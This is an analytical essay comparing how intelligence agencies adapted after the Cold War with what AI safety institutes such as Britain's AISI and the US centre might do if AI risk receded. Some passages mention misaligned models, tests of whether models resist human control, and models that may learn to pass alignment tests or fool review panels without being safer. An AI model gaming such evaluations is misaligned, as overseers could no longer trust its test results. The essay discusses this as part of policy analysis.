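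One case shows how little the CIA's daily routine had changed. In January 2000 the agency watched an al-Qaeda meeting in Malaysia and learned that one of the men there, Khalid al-Mihdhar, had a US visa. It did not put him on the State Department's watch list until 23 August 2001, when he was already in the country. Nineteen days later he helped hijack the aircraft that hit the Pentagon. A CIA employee told investigators he thought it was "not incumbent" even on the agency's bin Laden unit to put such people on the list. CIA officers had spent the Cold War following Soviet officials and had never been in the habit of keeping foreign terrorists out of the United States.

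### What happened to 340 recommendations

Missed clues are easy to find after an attack, so Zegart looked at what officials had understood beforehand. She collected twelve unclassified studies of American intelligence and counterterrorism from the years between the end of the Cold War and the September 11 attacks, including the Aspin-Brown Commission's report. The studies made 514 recommendations, 340 of them about the intelligence agencies. She then tried to find out what had happened to each one.

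| Result by September 2001 | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out in full | 35 | 10% |
| Carried out in part | 30 | 9% |
| Carried out, but nobody knew how far | 7 | 2% |
| No action | 268 | 79% |

She started with fourteen studies that congressional investigators had listed. She dropped seven because they came out after the attacks, were classified or dealt with agencies she wasn't studying, and added five that she found through a directory of advisory bodies and through interviews. The resulting twelve studies contained 559 recommendations. She left out 20 that proposed no definite action or dealt narrowly with saving money, and another 25 because she couldn't determine what had happened to them, even after asking three people.

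To judge the rest, she used government documents and interviewed people who had worked on the studies or in the agencies concerned. At least two sources rated each recommendation. When they disagreed, she took the answer more favourable to the agencies, so her figures should if anything make them look better than they were. But nearly all her sources spoke on condition of anonymity, which makes it hard for others to repeat her work, and the interviews took place between 2003 and 2005, when everyone knew the outcome.

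A simple count also treats every recommendation as equally important. Two long documents, one by the staff of the House intelligence committee and the other by the FBI, supplied 128 of the 340. Some recommendations conflicted. Nine of the twelve studies recommended that the agencies do more with human spies and one recommended that they do less, so no government could have carried out all of them. Zegart acknowledges that governments sometimes set up commissions to deflect blame, and that some of the proposals look short-sighted now.

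Some of the studies also came very late. The Hart-Rudman Commission, which examined national security as a whole, published its final report only in early 2001. This matters less than one might expect. The four studies that reported at least partly in 2000 or 2001 made 42 of the intelligence recommendations. If we remove all 42, and assume that every one of them was among the failures, the share with no action is still:

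(268 − 42) / (340 − 42) = 226 / 298, or about 76 percent.

Joshua Rovner and Austin Long made a more basic criticism in *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* (2006), a published exchange with Zegart about her earlier article. They thought she had assumed without good reason that a new threat requires a new organisation, and that she preferred central control whatever the threat. They also argued that the intelligence agencies had given accurate warning of the danger from terrorism and good warning of the attacks themselves, and that September 2001 was a national failure rather than an intelligence failure.

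Zegart's own evidence supports Rovner and Long on the general warnings, since Tenet had been telling Congress about bin Laden for years. The al-Mihdhar case counts against them on the attacks, because the CIA knew his name and that he had a visa but didn't tell the people who could have stopped him at the border. They are right, though, that not following a commission's advice is a failure only if the advice was good. The best evidence that it was good is that the investigations after the attacks found many of the same weaknesses.

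The recommendations mostly concerned how the agencies worked. About 84 percent dealt with personnel and information-sharing, coordination between agencies, setting priorities, or human spies. They are therefore good evidence that the agencies resisted reorganisation, but weaker evidence about whether the agencies wanted counterterrorism as a mission. An agency's leaders can welcome a task and still refuse to share files or send their best people to another agency for two years. Tenet declared in the late 1990s that intelligence officers had to serve in another agency before promotion to senior rank, and every agency ignored him, including the CIA.

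### Why so little changed

In *September 11 and the Adaptation Failure of U.S. Intelligence Agencies* (2005), the article that Rovner and Long criticised, Zegart blamed the agencies' failure to adapt on the nature of organisations, the self-interest of the people who might have reformed them, and the fragmented structure of the American government.

People in any organisation get attached to their routines, and as they specialise they lose sight of what their colleagues know. In the summer of 2001, FBI agents in Phoenix were worried about terrorists at flight schools, agents in Minneapolis had detained a suspicious flight student, and agents in New York were starting to look for al-Mihdhar. None of the three groups knew about the others. Private companies have these problems too, but a company that can't adapt may go bankrupt. Zegart thinks government agencies rarely fear that.

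Self-interest kept outsiders from reforming the intelligence agencies. A president gains a lot from an intelligence service that works, but has little time to change the CIA's personnel system and wins few votes by doing so. Members of Congress have even less to gain. Officials in the other agencies stood to lose control of their own staff and money if anyone centralised the system, and the structure of government helped them block it. The director of central intelligence was supposed to coordinate all the agencies but controlled less than 20 percent of the intelligence budget, because the defence secretary had the rest. Changing that required a law passed by majorities in both houses.

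These causes explain why reform fails, but because they are always present, they can't easily explain why Congress managed to create the CIA in 1947 or a Director of National Intelligence in 2004. In *The CIA and the Politics of US Intelligence Reform*, the political scientist Brent Durbin compares four periods between 1941 and 2015 to find what changed. He thinks reform depends largely on whether politicians agree about foreign threats and their country's place in the world. When they do, as in the early Cold War and just after September 2001, security matters more in politics and reform becomes worth their time. In the 1990s they no longer agreed on what the main danger was.

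Durbin adds that intelligence agencies can use secrecy to resist reform. Politicians usually make progress only after a leak or an investigation shows them what is happening inside. He rejects the idea that the agencies were simply designed to fail, but he isn't optimistic. Politicians have no reason to pursue reform in quiet times, and in a crisis they focus on avoiding blame and being seen to support reform, so they pay less attention to what it contains.

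Durbin's theory fits the timing better than Zegart's does. But it is hard to test, because politicians tend to agree around the time of an attack, and the attack alone might have been enough to bring about reform. Before 2001, senior officials under both Clinton and George W. Bush seem to have agreed that bin Laden was dangerous, but they hadn't agreed that he was more important than their other goals. If Durbin is right, the failure of reform in the 1990s is weaker evidence of what the agencies wanted, since politicians could have forced the changes and mostly didn't try.

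### The case that officials exaggerate

Unlike Zegart, who thinks the American government did too little about a serious danger, John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, thinks it usually overreacts to small ones. In his book *Overblown* (2006), he accused politicians and what he calls the "terrorism industry" of inflating threats. He had made much of the argument a year earlier in *Six Rather Unusual Propositions about Terrorism*, where he counted security officials, consultants, most of the media and nearly all politicians as part of the industry.

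Mueller attributes this to incentives. An expert who predicts an attack that never comes can say that the warning prevented it, but an expert who plays down a danger has no such excuse if something happens. Politicians face the same problem. Mueller also cites Benjamin Friedman's point that officials who say the threat is everywhere have a reason to spend money everywhere.

Mueller is best known for comparing risks. Even counting the victims of September 2001, international terrorists had killed about as many Americans since the late 1960s as lightning or accidents caused by deer had. He also cites a calculation that flying would be as dangerous as driving the same distance only if a set of hijackings like those of 11 September happened every month. Mueller and Stewart (2018), in *Terrorism and Bathtubs*, make similar comparisons with drug overdoses and car accidents.

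Mueller (2016) put an American's chance of dying in a terrorist attack inside the United States at about one in four million a year. The economist Alan Krueger estimated the lifetime risk at 1 in 69,000, compared with 1 in 88 for a car accident, according to the economics website Econlib. The two terrorism estimates roughly agree, since one in four million a year over 78 years comes to about 1 in 51,000.

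In a country of 300 million people, Mueller's yearly risk of one in four million means 75 deaths a year, or 3,000 over forty years. Terrorists killed very few people in most of those years and nearly 3,000 on September 11, 2001. Mueller's average correctly describes the past, but its accuracy as a forecast depends almost entirely on how often attacks of that size will happen, which is hard to estimate from a single case.

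His argument about overreaction doesn't have this weakness. He thinks terrorism does most of its harm through the fear it causes and how governments respond. One study he cites estimated that more than a thousand people died on the roads in the last months of 2001 because they drove instead of flying.

Mueller also gives an example of threat inflation from the 1990s, when the phrase "weapons of mass destruction" came to cover chemical and biological weapons as well as nuclear ones. A 1993 study for Congress estimated that a ton of sarin nerve gas, delivered perfectly over a crowded area in ideal conditions, could kill between 3,000 and 8,000 people. A moderate wind or sunshine would cut the deaths to about a tenth of that. Such an attack would be terrible, but it isn't comparable to a nuclear explosion in a city, and putting both in one category made it easier to overstate what a small state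 or a terrorist group could do.

None of this shows that agencies exaggerate threats because they have lost an enemy. In *Simplicity and Spook* (2005), Mueller argues that exaggeration of foreign threats has been common since 1945. Officials were therefore already doing it during the Cold War, so agencies with plenty of work may inflate threats too.

Mueller has also become less inclined to blame officials. In *Public opinion as a driver of the national security state* (2023), he argues that they respond to public fear more than they create it. The share of Americans who called terrorism the country's most important problem rose from zero the day before the attacks to 46 percent the day after, an increase no agency could have produced. In 2021, about 40 percent still worried that they or a relative might become victims, although officials and journalists had become much less alarmist by then.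 His account now puts more weight on political demand and less on agencies seeking new missions.

This doesn't fully clear the agencies of blame. Mueller compares the fear of terrorism with the fear of American communists, which probably peaked in 1954. In 1972 the FBI was still opening 65,000 new files in its search for them. By the mid-1970s the press had lost interest entirely, but 30 percent of the public still thought domestic communists were a serious danger. He thinks the apparatus built after 2001 could similarly outlast the fear that produced it.

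### Replies to Mueller

One reply is that few people die in terrorist attacks because the defences work. From just after the September 2001 attacks to 2023, Islamist terrorists killed about 100 people in the United States, and the authorities stopped more than 100 plots. Mueller answers that most of the plotters were too incompetent to have killed many people, and that there are far too many possible targets for guards to have deterred terrorists altogether. He may well be right about most plotters, but the death toll depends on the rare competent one, and nobody can count the attacks that people never tried.

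Bruce Schneier, a security specialist, reprints a summary of other objections in *John Mueller and Mark Stewart on the Risks of Terrorism*. Unlike household hazards such as bathtubs, terrorists may learn from experience and become more destructive. Terrorism also frightens people far more than household accidents do. Mueller would say that this is why governments should try to calm people down. But if people will be afraid anyway, and a large attack is likely to set off a war, then preventing the attack is worth much more than you would estimate by counting only the direct victims.

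In PRIO's *The Dangers of Alarmism*, Mueller concedes that some fears are justified and that governments sometimes underestimate threats. He also expected al-Qaeda to survive for a long time, and he accepts that an extreme event is sometimes followed by a worse one, as the First World War was by the Second.

The threat of terrorism seemed exaggerated in the 1990s. Until 2001, lightning had killed far more Americans than international terrorists had. Anyone who compared death tolls in 2000, as Mueller does, would have thought that Tenet was exaggerating, and would have been badly wrong within a year. Mueller could still be right that the response after 2001 was excessive. No other terrorist attack has been even a tenth as destructive as those of September 11, and he was one of the few people who said early on that they might remain unmatched.

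Zegart and Mueller disagree less than they appear to. Both rely on the Gilmore Commission, a panel on domestic preparedness for terrorism. Zegart counts fourteen of its recommendations among her 340. Mueller quotes the panel's judgment that even a serious chemical, biological or nuclear attack was highly unlikely to threaten the country's survival. The US government could have fixed its watch lists in 1999 without believing that terrorists might destroy the country.

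### Five missions compared

The table compares five of the missions that agencies took up, using the signs that help to separate mission-seeking from other explanations. The ratings in the last two rows are matters of judgment.

| | Drugs (Pentagon) | Economic espionage (FBI) | Serious crime (MI5) | Terrorism before 2001 (CIA and FBI) | Out-of-area operations (NATO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it? | Congress | The FBI, with support from politicians | MI5's leaders | Agencies and politicians, after attacks abroad | Member governments and American senators, with NATO's secretary general in favour |
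| Did the agency drop old work? | Hardly; it reused radar and aircraft | Partly | Partly, but it kept the staff | The CIA did in part; the FBI kept its drug cases | Yes, much of it |
| Did the agency resist? | Yes, for years | No, though the CIA refused to steal for companies | No, but the police did | It accepted the task and resisted reorganisation | Yes, at first |
| Did money follow? | Some, and it later fell | Some, along with a new law | No | Slowly, then very fast after the attacks | No, most members were cutting |
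| Evidence of mission-seeking | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Weak to moderate | Weak to moderate |
| How real was the danger? | Real, but the military could do little about it | Real, though the early figures were poor | Real, but not new | Grave | Grave for people in the Balkans, limited for NATO's members |

Nobody invented any of these dangers. MI5's crime work comes closest to supporting the cynical view, but the criminals were real. Baroness Hilton raised a better objection when she proposed giving the spare resources to the police, because a danger can be serious without justifying giving the job to a particular agency.

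The FBI's work on economic espionage gets a moderate rating because the thefts were real but the bureau itself promoted the mission. Zegart calls China's later campaign of theft sustained and successful in the Hoover Institution's *American Spies Are Fighting the Last War, Again*, written twenty years after the September 11 attacks.

Terrorism is the hardest case to rate. The agencies may have wanted some of the counterterrorism money for other things, so the rating isn't simply "weak". The evidence on the other side is that FBI managers wouldn't give up drug cases and only five analysts were working on bin Laden.

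The agencies did little about the environmental and health problems in Bush's 1991 review. This is also some evidence that they weren't inventing threats to justify their existence, since those problems would have been useful for that purpose.

### A selfish reason to raise a true alarm

The last two rows of the table don't depend on each other. MI5 had a selfish reason to want the work against the IRA, and the IRA was bombing London at the time. The Pentagon didn't want to chase drug smugglers, but its reluctance didn't make military patrols a good way to reduce drug use. An agency's motives can explain why it warns of a danger, but we have to examine the danger itself to find out whether the agency is right.

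Motives do affect how much we should learn from a warning, and a made-up example shows by how much. Suppose that, before anyone speaks, we think there is a 20 percent chance that some new danger is serious. An agency with nothing to gain would sound the alarm 90 percent of the time if the danger were serious and only 10 percent of the time if it weren't. After hearing its alarm, we should put the chance that the danger is serious at:

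(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.18 / 0.26, or about 69 percent.

Now suppose the agency needs a new mission. It still sounds the alarm 90 percent of the time if the danger is serious, but also 60 percent of the time if it isn't:

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66, or about 27 percent.

A warning from an agency that gains from being believed is much weaker evidence than a disinterested one, but it should still make us slightly more confident that the danger is real. It would be evidence against the danger only if the agency warned more often when there was no danger than when there was a real one.

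When a warning is this weak, most of the evidence has to come from somewhere else. For al-Qaeda, there was public evidence that didn't depend on trusting the CIA. By the time Tenet wrote his memo in December 1998, bin Laden had publicly called for attacks on Americans anywhere in the world, and his followers had bombed two US embassies.

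## What would an AI safety body do if its threat receded?

Like Tenet's CIA, Britain's AI Security Institute stands to gain when people believe its warnings. In October 2026 the government promised it an extra £120 million, and a month later its directors told the prime minister that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. Tenet was right about al-Qaeda, so a financial interest alone is no reason to dismiss the directors' warning.

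An *AI safety body* is a public institution that tests, monitors or regulates advanced AI to prevent serious harm. Governments set up the first ones in 2023, and the threat they were founded to address has not yet receded. Any prediction of what they would do if it did must therefore draw mainly on older agencies, although the changes governments have already made to these bodies' missions offer a few clues.

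### Britain's institute changes its name

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test the most powerful AI models, often before companies release them. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office. It had taken on a crime mission fifteen months after it was founded, compared with 87 years for MI5.

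Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security "from the start". Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, disagreed. *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports his view that the government had earlier promised to tackle a wider range of harms through the institute and was now cutting bias out of its work. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, warned that the government might use security to justify giving AI systems "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" and approving them for military use before they were ready.

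Hogarth and Birtwhistle could both be right if the institute had always cared most about weapons and hacking but had also been expected to look at other things. Kyle removed some dangers from the institute's list and added others, whereas NATO and the FBI mostly added to theirs.

The name change followed a political decision, and the danger had not receded. Kyle (2025) told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute," and linked the change to the government's plans for economic growth. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee on the same day, Kyle (2025) noted a "clear upward trend" over 18 months in the AI capabilities that matter most to national security. He added that the government could not ignore possible risks from the models themselves, as well as from people who misuse them. There is little sign that the institute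 had asked for a new name, though its chair welcomed the new team.

### The American centre

The Biden administration announced a similar institute within the Commerce Department at about the same time as the British one. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump wants people to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Some experts call the term more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). While all flights in the country were grounded, the homeland security secretary corrected a reporter for saying "AI" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*).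 Since the new name follows the president's vocabulary, it isn't evidence about the danger.

The centre was already struggling by then. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets. The centre had stopped publishing its research, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. One director lost the job within days of his appointment in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026), and the head of the centre's parent agency has filled in since.

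Congress may make the centre's position more secure. In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to write the centre into law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, up from the "up to $10 million" provided for fiscal 2026. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, said $20 million was not enough and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment. He admitted that nobody yet knew how much money the centre needed. The Aspin-Brown Commission had reached much the same conclusion about the CIA, after decades of experience with intelligence budgets.

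The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the new session begins in January 2027. In *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, Dille (2026) expects Democrats to take the majority then.

OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money. Niskanen expected a bureau's suppliers to lobby for it, and here the lobbying comes from a company whose models the centre tests. OpenAI may think the tests are useful, but a voluntary federal tester is also easier for a company to deal with than fifty different state laws. Obernolte has been working on a wider draft that would combine the centre's legal status with limits on many of those laws.

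### How serious was the danger in late 2026?

METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the AI company Anthropic's risk report on its own models as of July 2026. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, which means an AI system pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, mainly because they thought the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

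METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined a related danger, that AI could speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the end of November. They said that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable evidence those techniques would work on much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). They also said they were highly uncertain, which officials trying to inflate a threat would probably have left out. Burnham had the letter published and gave the institute more work. *We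 need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, announced that AISI would publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting and offer its expertise to other countries.

So the threat these bodies were founded to address has grown, if anything, and it would have to shrink a lot before any of them ran short of work.

### What these bodies could reuse

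Wallander's distinction between general and specific assets helps to predict what an AI safety body would do, because an institution usually turns to tasks its existing people and tools can handle. AISI tests models and does research. A stronger body might also require companies to get a licence before training or releasing a powerful model, and track the advanced chips used for training. The nearest current proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026. It would require independent audits, reports of serious incidents and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The table covers both a testing institute and a hypothetical body with licensing and chip-tracking powers.

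| Asset | Which body has it? | What else could it do? |
|---|---|---|
| Software for running tests | Both | Test almost any AI product |
| Staff who can find weaknesses in models | Both | Cyber security, fraud, government purchasing |
| Early access to unreleased models | Both | Little, if companies stopped releasing stronger ones |
| Tests of whether a model would resist human control | Both | Little |
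| A register of advanced chips | The stronger body | Trade restrictions, sanctions, industrial policy |
| Power to refuse a licence | The stronger body | Almost anything a government wants from an AI company |

The testing institute's general assets are mostly skills that other employers also want. If it closed, its staff would find work and some of its tools would survive, since other countries' institutes already use its testing software. The stronger body's general assets are legal powers and information about companies. These are more useful to a government for other purposes, so if the threat receded, the government would be more tempted to repurpose them.

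### If alignment methods proved reliable

Suppose researchers found training methods that kept AI systems under control even when the systems were far more capable than people, and outsiders could check that a developer had used those methods. The danger of losing control would then shrink, but the danger of misuse might not, because a system that reliably obeys its user will also obey a criminal unless its developer has made it refuse.

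A testing institute would probably move its people to work on weapons, hacking and fraud. AISI already has staff working on all of these, so the move would be as easy as MI5's from Soviet spies to the IRA. It might also be right. But a budget that stayed exactly the same would be suspicious, because there is no reason the remaining dangers should need as many people as all the dangers did before the threat receded.

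Part of the old work would also remain, because somebody would have to check that each new model had been trained properly. The American road safety agency still crashes new cars into walls, although engineers have known for decades how to build safer cars. But routine checks need fewer senior researchers than an unsolved problem does. The polio foundation faced this after 1955, when children still needed vaccinating but its most exciting research was over. AISI's researchers would probably look for another hard problem. One candidate is how chatbots persuade people, the subject of a large study already described on the institute's website.

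The stronger body could easily defend its licences. It could truthfully say, even thirty years later, that one developer who skipped the methods might cause a catastrophe. Companies that already had licences might support it, because a licence requirement makes it harder for new competitors to enter the market. The chip register would be harder to justify. If the reliable methods were cheap, few developers would try to avoid them, and the body would need another reason to know where every chip was, which officials who enforce trade restrictions could provide.

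### If progress stalled

The METR review of misalignment suggests that if the risk is low mainly because models aren't capable enough, it should stay fairly low while their capabilities stall, even if nobody has solved alignment. It could still grow somewhat, because people would keep giving existing models more access to money, software and machines.

Dangerous abilities would also spread. AISI found that the best *open-weight* models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking abilities of the leading closed models released four to seven months before them. If the closed models stopped improving, the open ones would probably catch up within a year or so. A testing institute's early access to closed models would then lose much of its value, because anyone could download an equally capable one. The institute would have more reason to study how banks, hospitals and power companies were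 using AI.

People are already suggesting work of this kind for AISI, because its early access to new models is uncertain rather than because the threat has receded. In September 2026 the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute lost access for 17 days. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) argues that AISI can no longer count on early access. It proposes that, as well as testing models before release, AISI should help British companies that check AI systems win business, set requirements for checking AI in critical infrastructure, and research ways to verify what AI developers and AI agents are doing. The paper acknowledges that helping companies win business would need a deliberate political decision to widen AISI's mandate, and it warns against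 overstretching the institute's staff.

This is a bit like Lugar's advice to NATO, since friendly outsiders are looking for ways to keep an institution relevant. Their case for research on verification is good whether or not progress continues. Promoting British testing companies is riskier. They cite a government estimate that the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. An institute meant to help it grow would find it awkward to announce that some testing was no longer necessary.

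If AI progress stalled, there would be a good case for keeping the stronger body as insurance. A better training method might restart progress without any new chips, and perhaps without warning. An unmaintained chip register would also go out of date within a few years as owners sold or replaced their equipment, and like the satellites Gates wanted to keep, it would be slow to rebuild. But the body could too easily treat every small improvement in AI as the end of the stall. A government could reduce this problem by maintaining the register but suspending the licences, which would slow companies down more than the register would.

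### If officials stopped believing in the danger

Politicians can also lose interest while the danger stays the same or grows. This has partly happened already in Britain and the United States. Britain's institute took a new name that suited the government, kept its staff and went on studying the risk of losing control of AI. The American centre lost its directors and stopped publishing.

If the government continued to doubt the danger from AI, a testing institute would probably describe as much of its old work as it could in terms that ministers liked. It could present a test of whether a model can deceive its operators as a test of whether a company's products are secure. This relabelling would be a fairly harmless way to seek a new mission, and might even preserve useful research. But a small institute might not get the chance, because the government could stop funding it.

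The stronger body would have more enemies, since companies would want to end its licensing. It would also be more useful to a government with other priorities. A president who dismissed the risk of losing control of AI might still want the body to track a foreign rival's chips, or to withhold a licence from a company that had displeased him. He could redirect the body without its leaders seeking the change, as happened with the FBI's immigration work in 2025.

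### Where the comparison breaks down

The AI bodies are tiny. American intelligence in the early 1990s cost about 3,000 times as much as the American centre does now. No town depends on the centre for jobs, and it has no satellite fleet to keep in use. It looks more like the Dutch foreign intelligence service that Lubbers closed. The centre's legal position is also weak. If Lewis's findings apply to it, the House bill might protect it more by writing it into law than by giving it extra money.

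They also have hardly any power to compel anyone. AISI is a research organisation within a government department, according to the page carrying *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). It relies on companies to share their models. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still unpublished.

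This means an AI safety body may understate a danger as well as exaggerate it. An intelligence agency with its own satellites can alarm people and still observe its target. But an institute that needs a company's permission has a reason not to upset the company, and a centre that reports to the White House has a reason not to upset the president. Critics told ABC News they feared that officials might mute the American centre's findings to please the industry.

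The biggest difference is how anyone would know that the danger had gone. The Soviet flag was lowered on 25 December 1991, but no such visible event would mark the end of the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made the models safer or only taught them to pass the tests.

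Whether a threat has receded can be a matter of judgement, as Anthropic's own ratings show. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company rated the risk in high-stakes settings as low instead of very low, although it said the evidence could still support the earlier rating. A similar judgement could lower the rating again.

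The threat from AI could also come back faster than a military one. Russia needed many years to rebuild its army after 1991, but a company can release a much more capable model within months of the last one.

### Expiry dates

An expiry date makes an agency's supporters argue for keeping it, as the deadline for the Dutch service did. The House bill sets a mild version of such a date by authorising money only until 2032. But Congress often keeps funding programmes after their authorisation lapses, so the date wouldn't close the centre by itself.

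A draft federal AI law from June 2026 would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The same draft would extend a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, keeping it in force until 2035. That law also began with an expiry date, and its history suggests that legislators tend to renew such laws.

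Expiry dates would probably do more good on an AI safety body's powers than on its staff, because security agencies in the 1990s kept their powers more easily than their money. A government could let licensing and chip-tracking powers expire every few years unless the legislature renewed them, while giving the testing staff steadier funding. However, companies might delay complying in the hope that the powers would soon lapse.

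### Outside reviews

Bush's 1991 review asked the users of intelligence what they needed. A review of an AI safety body would have to ask how dangerous AI still was, and neither the body nor the AI companies should be the only source of the answer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) objects that claims about AI safety still rest on tests by the companies or by testers they choose, and proposes an independent organisation to accredit and fund evaluators.

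METR's two reviews show how much the terms of a review matter. For the October review, METR's reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part, though it removed nothing. For the November review, METR saw extensive private data. Anthropic could still remove confidential information, but METR had the right to disclose any removals.

Even a fair panel could close a body by mistake if it reviewed the danger often enough. Suppose the danger is still serious, and that each year an independent panel has a 10 percent chance of wrongly declaring it over. The chance of at least one false all-clear in five years is:

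1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41, or 41 percent.

If the government waited for two all-clears in a row, the chance would fall to about 4 percent. But waiting would also cause a delay once the danger really had gone. If the panel correctly recognises that 90 percent of the time, two all-clears in a row would take a little over two years on average, compared with just over one year for the first.

This calculation assumes that the panel's mistakes in different years are unrelated, which is doubtful. If models had learned to pass the panel's tests, the panel would probably make the same mistake every year. A second panel with different tests would protect against this better than asking the first panel again.

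### Narrow purposes for data

A chip register would need limits like those the German constitutional court put on the BND's intercepts. A government might collect the records to find dangerous training runs and then use them for tax investigations or trade disputes. Companies that expected this would have a reason to hide their chips. The law could list the permitted purposes and require officials to label any record that left the register and to delete old records.

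Testing institutes have a less obvious version of this problem, because when they find that a model can break into widely used software, they also learn something that a hostile hacker or a friendly intelligence service would like to know. AISI works closely with Britain's national security community, which helps it warn defenders quickly. But companies might share less with AISI if they thought its findings would be used for spying, so it needs a clear rule about who gets the findings and how they can be used.

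### A named successor

MI5 could drop its crime work partly because SOCA was there to do it. Other bodies could plausibly take over most of AISI's work too. The National Cyber Security Centre could take the hacking tests, the police could take criminal misuse, and the defence ministry's laboratory and a new AI Biosecurity Lab could share the work on weapons. The new lab will get £100 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

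The institute's research on losing control of AI has no obvious successor. This is the work it would need to hand over most carefully, and the Dutch lost a similar task when they closed the IDB. A law could name a successor for each task and require it to keep a few people who understood the work. It would also help if the successor had no say in when the institute closed, since the police and MI5 showed how much one agency can want another's work.

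### The cost of closing too early

Keeping a small testing institute is cheap. ABC News' comparison implies that AISI's budget was roughly $80 million a year before the latest increase. If being without it during a sudden return of the danger would lead to an extra $8 billion of harm, then a 1 percent chance of that happening each year is enough to justify the cost:

0.01 × $8 billion = $80 million.

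All the numbers except the budget are invented, and any agency can make its work look worthwhile by imagining a bad enough disaster. The calculation should also count only harm that the institute would have prevented. For a licensing body, it would have to include what the rules cost companies and their customers, which could be many times the body's budget. It is therefore reasonable to demand much better evidence of continuing danger to keep a licensing body than to keep a testing institute.

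An institute can also lose its usefulness without closing, as the CIA's clandestine service did when it almost stopped hiring. The people who can test the most advanced models have plenty of better-paid offers, and their knowledge goes out of date quickly. If a government wanted to shrink AISI during a quiet period, it would do better to keep recruiting a few people each year than to freeze hiring and wait for existing staff to leave.

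Britain could easily have closed its AI safety institute in February 2025, when ministers were more interested in growth than in safety. Twenty months later they were giving it another £120 million. If they had closed it, they would have had to start by looking for staff.
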